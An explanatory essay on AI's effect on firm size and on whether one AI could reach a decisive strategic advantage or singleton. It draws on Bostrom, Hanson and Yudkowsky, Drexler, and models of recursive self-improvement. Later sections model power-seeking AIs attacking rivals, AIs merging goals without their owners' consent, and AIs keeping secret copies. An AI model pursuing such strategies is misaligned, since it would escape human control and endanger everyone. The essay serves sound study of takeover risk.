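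Large firms are also adopting AI first. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, 49.9% of the largest 1% of firms mentioned AI in their job postings in 2025, compared with 1.3% of firms in the smallest third. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 executives, more than half of whom worked at firms that had already invested in AI, though many smaller firms were only beginning to. This could widen large firms' lead, or small firms may just be a few years behind.

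The studies that follow firms after they adopt AI mostly measure employment, and their findings conflict. *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched AI spending with workforce records for 21,559 US firms. Employment grew by roughly 10% after adoption at the firms that spent the most on AI, while light users showed no significant change. The heavy spenders may have been firms that were about to expand anyway. Even if AI caused all of the growth, a company of 100 people would grow to only 110, far short of a conglomerate that takes over whole industries.

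*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2% of firms reported employment reductions, but that firms that had built AI into more of their operations tended to lose jobs. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, over 90% of firms saw no measurable effect of AI on headcount in three years (reported in TechForge, 2026). But headcount is a poor measure of size here. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicts billion-dollar companies with one employee, which would be tiny if measured by headcount.

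Evidence on outsourcing is thinner still, and most of it comes from freelance websites. A study by Demirci and colleagues, summarised in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found that postings for jobs that are easy to automate fell after ChatGPT's release, relative to postings for more manual work. This could reflect firms bringing work back inside, but *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that these sites cover a small part of the labour market and largely leave out what happens within firms.

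Companies that use AI for work they used to outsource may not be bringing that work in-house. A company that stops hiring a freelance translator and uses ChatGPT instead has replaced one outside supplier with another. To find out whether agents make firms larger, economists would need to know whether companies that use them heavily buy more or less from other companies, including their AI providers. There seems to be almost no published evidence on this.

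## Could one AI agent gain control of everything?

One AI agent could gain control of everything if it got so far ahead of its rivals that it could stop them from catching up, or if several powerful AIs merged into one. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, though probably not yet enough to turn a lead of a few months into lasting control. Rivals could also defend themselves or join forces against the leader.

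### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom (2005) explains in *What is a Singleton?* that the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxes and land allocation. It may still leave most decisions to others. A superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than people at almost everything, might enforce a few basic rules so discreetly that people would hardly notice it.

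Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how AI could produce a singleton:

1. One project builds an AI with roughly human ability before anyone else does.
2. The AI becomes good enough at AI research to pass the "crossover", after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work.
3. Progress speeds up, so a lead of a few months becomes a large difference in ability.
4. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to achieve complete world domination.
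5. The leader uses that advantage to stop everyone else from catching up.

The third step depends on how fast the AI improves. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of this part of the book, gives Bostrom's three categories of takeoff, the move from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

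Bostrom gives the example of a one-year takeoff, in which the AI takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to become superintelligent. If the second project is six months behind, it is three months short of the crossover when the leader becomes superintelligent. If only one month behind, it has already passed the crossover, and the leader has a month to win before it faces another superintelligence.

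The fifth step assumes that the leader wants control. Bostrom and others think most ambitious goals would give an AI a reason to want it, because a powerful rival might interfere with those goals. A company or government with the same advantage might decide not to use it.

### Why customers are not enough

A company that sold every AI agent in the world would still have to obey courts, pay taxes and rely on governments to protect its data centres. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive. At 10,000 times, it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than to let it steal the world's resources.

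AI budgets have grown a lot since then. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold increase to match Christiano's project at 10,000 times its starting productivity. Another participant in the discussion objected that an AI wouldn't need a large share of the economy, since controlling the main armies might be enough. But that would be a military or political success rather than a commercial one.

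The size of the advantage needed to take control also depends on the opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition didn't end up governing even Iraq. Controlling every country would require far more than defeating one country's army.

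The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Participants in the reading group disagreed about whether it could have done so, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and industry to Germany. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found that hard. An AI might find it easier than such a group if it could act without persuading a government or an army.

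### How a lead grows

Suppose two developers follow the same path and the second is four months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable. With a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months, the ratio is

2^(L/D)

It never changes, however long the race goes on.

Now suppose that the leader's capability follows 1/(T − t), where t is today's date and T is the date on which the formula reaches infinity. With the same lag of four months, the ratio is

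(T − t + 4)/(T − t)

| Months before the leader reaches T | Ratio if capability doubles every four months | Ratio if capability follows 1/(T − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 41 |

With a year to go, the race looks closer on the second path. Most of the leader's advantage appears in the last few weeks, so rivals might not see the danger until very late. Real capability can't become infinite, so the formula must eventually fail, but Bostrom's argument still works if the formula holds until the leader can win.

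Growth can also slow in percentage terms, and the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's then shrinks. If each project's capability rises with the square of its age, a leader with a four-month head start is 4 times as capable as the follower eight months after the leader began, but only 1.15 times as capable after 60 months.

A constant ratio of resources between leader and follower doesn't necessarily keep the follower safe. Some economic models of conflict assume that the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources, and others assume that it depends on the difference. If it depends on the ratio, a leader with 8 units against 4 has the same chance of winning as a leader with 2 against 1. Under a common formula based on the difference, the chance is 73% with 2 units against 1 and 98% with 8 against 4. So an ordinary exponential race could still end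 in domination if the difference in resources decides conflicts.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

Whether growth is exponential or faster depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure this feedback with a number, E. It is the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability.

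- If E is below 1, the growth rate falls and progress gradually fizzles out.
- If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If E is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

The path 1/(T − t) corresponds to an E of 2. If efficiency currently doubles every four months and E stays at 2, the formula reaches infinity in about six months. If E is instead 1.1, it takes almost five years, which gives rivals and governments far more time to react.

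Automating research doesn't guarantee an E above 1. AI systems could do all the work of human researchers and still make slower progress each year if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities. The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they set at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second, which nobody has measured well, is how much research effort rises with AI capability. The third is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The acceleration sustains itself if

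1 × (extra research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold.

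Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is probably an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably grown. The threshold is uncertain too. Here it is for three published estimates of yearly progress in algorithms, if research effort still triples each year:

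| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The calculation suggests that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, but doesn't rule out that it is.

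The companies' own figures suggest that the feedback is getting stronger. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started out tiny, so the growth shows rapid adoption but not how much research the AI did.

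Several things could stop an acceleration after it starts. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. The run then needs about half as much computing power, and further improvements to that process can't help much. A shortage of chips can have a similar effect. Some algorithms work better only at large scale, so an AI that is brilliant at research might invent methods that its owner couldn't use until the owner had built more data centres.

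The delay between one improvement and the next also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it alongside the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further progress. If each round of improvement makes research 10% more productive but takes six months of training and testing, productivity takes more than three and a half years to double. If each round takes a week, doubling takes less than two months. A developer four months behind would be less than one round behind in the slow case and about 17 rounds behind in the fast one.

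So far, the evidence is closer to the exponential case, in which a lead of a few months stays about the same. Even that growth depends on companies adding researchers and chips every year, so it could slow if they ran short of money. An AI that is excellent at optimising algorithms could still be mediocre at politics, manufacturing or war. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked skills, such as optimising algorithms, than in all skills at once.

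### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Hanson thinks progress usually comes from many small improvements by many people in different places. Firms copy each other's ideas, hire each other's staff and sell each other better tools, so a leader has trouble keeping its gains to itself. People have also tried for centuries to improve how they innovate, and no company has outgrown the rest of the world that way. If intelligence consists of many skills and a great deal of knowledge, one project is unlikely to find all the missing pieces first.

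AI research does leak, and Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, lists conference papers, published code and the movement of staff and interns among the ways that ideas spread. He notes that an inventor still gets a brief monopoly, because others need time to copy even an idea that nobody hides. That monopoly gives little advantage when growth is exponential, but in the faster case, a monopoly of even a month could be decisive close to T.

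Yudkowsky replied that small changes can have enormous effects on intelligence. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same basic design, but only humans have built cities and rockets. He also argued that past innovation is weak evidence about AI self-improvement, because human inventors kept the same brains while their tools got better, whereas an AI could improve its own mind. He added that a project needn't share its discoveries, and that they might not work in a rival AI with a different design.

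He compared the process to the first nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.9994 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out. At 1.0006 times, it doubles about every 1,150 generations, which took two minutes in that reactor. Because a tiny change in the strength of the feedback can have a huge effect, an E slightly below 1 shouldn't be very reassuring. Unlike a chain reaction in uranium, though, the process has to wait months for a training run.

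In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned the game from its rules alone. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple general method could overtake centuries of human knowledge in days. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, while an AI that could run the world would need to be good at a great many tasks.

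Language models have since given both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. One general method has replaced many specialised programs, as Yudkowsky expected. But the method needed vast amounts of human writing, and several companies mastered it within a few years of each other. Those companies keep overtaking one another, and open-weight models follow close behind. That looks more like what Hanson expected, although it doesn't establish what would happen once AI did most of the research.

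Kokotajlo (2019) disputes a similar case against a decisive advantage, which holds that growth will be continuous and many projects will stay close together. Gradual growth can still favour a leader if it is fast. If AI made progress ten times as fast as before, a three-year lead would equal thirty years of progress at the old pace, and a four-month lead would equal a little over three years. The shorter lead might be enough to win a war but hardly enough to rule every country.

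In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questions whether there would be a single ruling agent. He describes a future with many specialised AI services, each built for a limited task such as designing chips, testing software or translating contracts. Together they could do anything that a superintelligent agent could, including AI research. The services would then improve AI technology without any single AI rewriting itself or seeking power. People would use each improvement in the next service they chose to build.

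Yudkowsky had already answered Holden Karnofsky's similar proposal in 2012 to build AI as a tool that gives advice and doesn't act. Yudkowsky argued that most of the danger comes from a system's ability to find good plans in a complicated world, whether or not it carries them out itself. Keeping AI as a tool is also a commercial problem, because people pay for agents that finish a job without asking at every step. This is why companies now sell agents that shop and negotiate.

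Drexler's description still fits much of today's market, in which millions of copies of a model do short tasks for different principals and then stop. Together the copies are highly capable, but they aren't working on a shared project. They would become more like one agent if they shared memories, pursued a common goal over months and could transfer money and computing power to each other.

### Attack, defence and lag

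A leader also has to attack before its rivals are ready. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two power-seeking AIs, one of which starts earlier. Three lengths of time decide the outcome:

- Attack time is how long the first AI takes to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables the second.
- Defence time is how long the second AI takes to build a defence that stops such an attack.
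- Lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first.

One AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build its defence, so it is ready on day 18. If an attack takes 30 days, both AIs survive, but if it takes 10, only the first one does. This timing favours attackers, because a defender starts late and still has to build its defence.

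The rule doesn't include the time each AI needs to become powerful, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both. They conclude, against Bostrom, that the shape of the growth path doesn't matter. But this follows from their assumption that a finished defence always works, however strong the attacker is. If a much stronger attacker could break through, a growth path like 1/(T − t) would matter.

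Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate that when the average lag is 15 days, the average attack time 30 days and the average defence time 3 days, the chance of a single survivor is only about 0.3%. This figure assumes that the lag and the attack time usually stay within 3 days of their averages. If their standard deviations were 10 days instead of 3, the chance would be about 20%. Nobody knows these times to within a few days, so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for forecasting.

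An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%. If failure leads to severe retaliation and is valued at −300, the chance must be above 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think that making failed attacks worse for the attacker is one of the more practical ways to prevent a single winner.

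Uncertainty and having many rivals also discourage attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to build a defence first. An attacker that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival. If it has a 90% chance against each one, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, it has a 59% chance of beating all five of five rivals and a 35% chance of beating all ten of ten. But if all ten ran on the same model or the same cloud software, one weakness could disable them all.

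The balance between attack and defence may change as AI improves. If a program has 100 security flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender hasn't fixed the one the attacker found. If the defender can find and fix all 100, the attacker has none left to exploit. Better AI could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, provided that defenders install the fixes. Factories, power stations and people would still have weaknesses that software updates can't fix.

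### When rivals join forces

A leader that can beat any one rival may still lose to several together. Suppose five developers are each four months behind the leader and can add their strengths together. If growth is exponential and the leader stays twice as capable as each rival, any three rivals together will always be stronger than the leader. If capability instead follows 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T, all five together equal the leader one month before T and fall behind after that. In that case, the rivals have to see the danger and agree on a response while the leader's advantage still looks manageable.

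Coalitions have sometimes stopped a dominant power and sometimes failed to. Napoleon defeated several coalitions before one defeated him, whereas the states around the Mediterranean never combined effectively against Rome. Each member of a coalition would like the others to do the fighting, and the leader can offer one of them a good deal to stay out. AIs in a coalition could communicate and plan much faster than eighteenth-century diplomats, but so could the leader's agents trying to divide them.

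Governments are the most likely members of such a coalition today, because they control the armies, the power supply and the land data centres stand on. They could interfere with the leader's AI without matching it, by cutting off the developer's electricity, blocking its chip imports or threatening to bomb its buildings. A nuclear-armed state that was losing the race could still do unacceptable damage. The same threats make a close race dangerous, because a country that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to strike before that happens.

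### Merging instead of fighting

Several powerful AIs could also produce a singleton without any of them winning. Wei Dai, whose argument about companies staffed by copies of one AI concerned shared goals, applied the idea to rivals in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Two people can't combine their wants into one mind, but two AIs might be able to build a new AI that pursues a weighted combination of their goals:

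w × A's goal + (1 − w) × B's goal

They would then hand over everything they owned to it.

The AIs would gain by avoiding a war. Suppose A and B control 100 units of resources between them, a war would destroy 30, and A would have an 80% chance of winning. On average, A would have 56 units after a war and B would have 14. A merger would save the 30, so any deal that gives A between 56 and 86 is better for both. If they split the saving equally, the new AI would use 71 units for A's goal and 29 for B's. B would get much less than A, but about twice what it could expect from fighting.

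Even without a war, separate AIs have to spend resources guarding against each other. They may also want different things. If one wants land on Earth and another wants materials in space, a merged AI could satisfy both goals more fully than an equal split of everything would.

If AIs that merge into one agent disagree about the future, the weight the agent gives each of them may have to change over time. Andrew Critch showed in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that an efficient merged agent gives more weight to the party whose predictions turn out to be right. Each side accepts this in advance because each expects to be right. An AI whose predictions were badly wrong could end up with almost no influence over the agent it helped build.

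The merger is only as reliable as the proof that each side is honest. Dai has discussed a procedure in which both AIs watch the construction of the new one, check its code and then transfer their resources to it, so neither has to trust the other's account of its goals. But today's developers can't read a model's goals from its weights, so watching the construction might not reveal what the new AI would do. It also doesn't show whether either AI has kept a secret copy of itself in another data centre, with enough money to start again.

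The transfer is risky. If A hands over its resources first, B can keep its own and attack. They could each transfer 1% at a time, but this works only if no single step gives one side enough power to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite two reasons, from the political scientist James Fearon, why rational opponents may fight even though a bargain would leave both better off. They may hide what they know, or they may be unable to promise credibly that they won't attack later. A verified merger would solve the second problem, since the old AIs would no longer exist to break the promise, but not the first, because each side gets a larger weight in the merger by exaggerating its strength.

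Unequal growth makes agreement even harder. If A expects its chance of winning to rise from 80% to 95% within a month, it has a reason to wait, and B has a reason to merge or attack immediately. B may accept a small weight in a merger now because it expects a smaller one later. A developer that is only slightly behind might get much better terms by negotiating early.

A treaty requires less trust than a merger, because each AI keeps its own goals and resources and can resume competing if the other cheats. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, much as they count missiles under arms-control treaties. Software is harder to count, though, because anyone with a copy of the weights can make another in minutes. If agents could reliably read each other's code, each could make its cooperation depend on what the other's code does, as in a program equilibrium.

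A treaty becomes a singleton if it can enforce itself and nobody can leave. Bostrom describes a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. Suppose an agent loses 3 units of value by following the code and gains 1 unit from each other follower. It would be worse off joining two other followers but better off joining four, and each new member makes joining more attractive. This network effect could unite agents that started with quite different goals. They could keep pursuing those goals within the rules, as citizens of a democracy do.

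People may also object to a merger. As long as companies own the AIs, an agreement to combine the AIs' goals would need the owners' consent and probably a regulator's. If the AIs could merge without that consent, their owners would already have lost control of them.

### How long could several powers last?

Several AIs could remain separate if none could defeat the rest before they responded and they didn't trust one another enough to merge. Leaks and diminishing returns would keep their abilities close. Strong defences and the threat of retaliation would discourage attacks. Distance could help too, since a colony in space might be out of reach of the strongest power on Earth.

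A world with several powerful AIs might still be tense. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the constant risk of an attempted takeover among the reasons people consider such a world unstable. Any new weapon or breakthrough could upset the balance of power, so every AI would have to keep watching for one.

Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long-term trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations, and to problems, such as arms races, that only a single authority may be able to solve. Reliable lie detection and better surveillance would make a singleton easier to create, while strong encryption could make some kinds harder. The trend is weak evidence on its own, because many empires have broken up and the world has more independent countries now than in 1945.

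Bostrom also suggests that a singleton might last forever, because it could use surveillance and other technology to prevent any challenge. If so, even a small yearly risk of one forming adds up. If a balance between several powers has a 1% chance each year of ending in a singleton, the chance that it does so is 63% within a century and 95% within three centuries. But if the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year as defences improved, the total risk would stay below 2%. And if a singleton were as likely to break up in any year as a new one was to form, the world would be without one about half the time.
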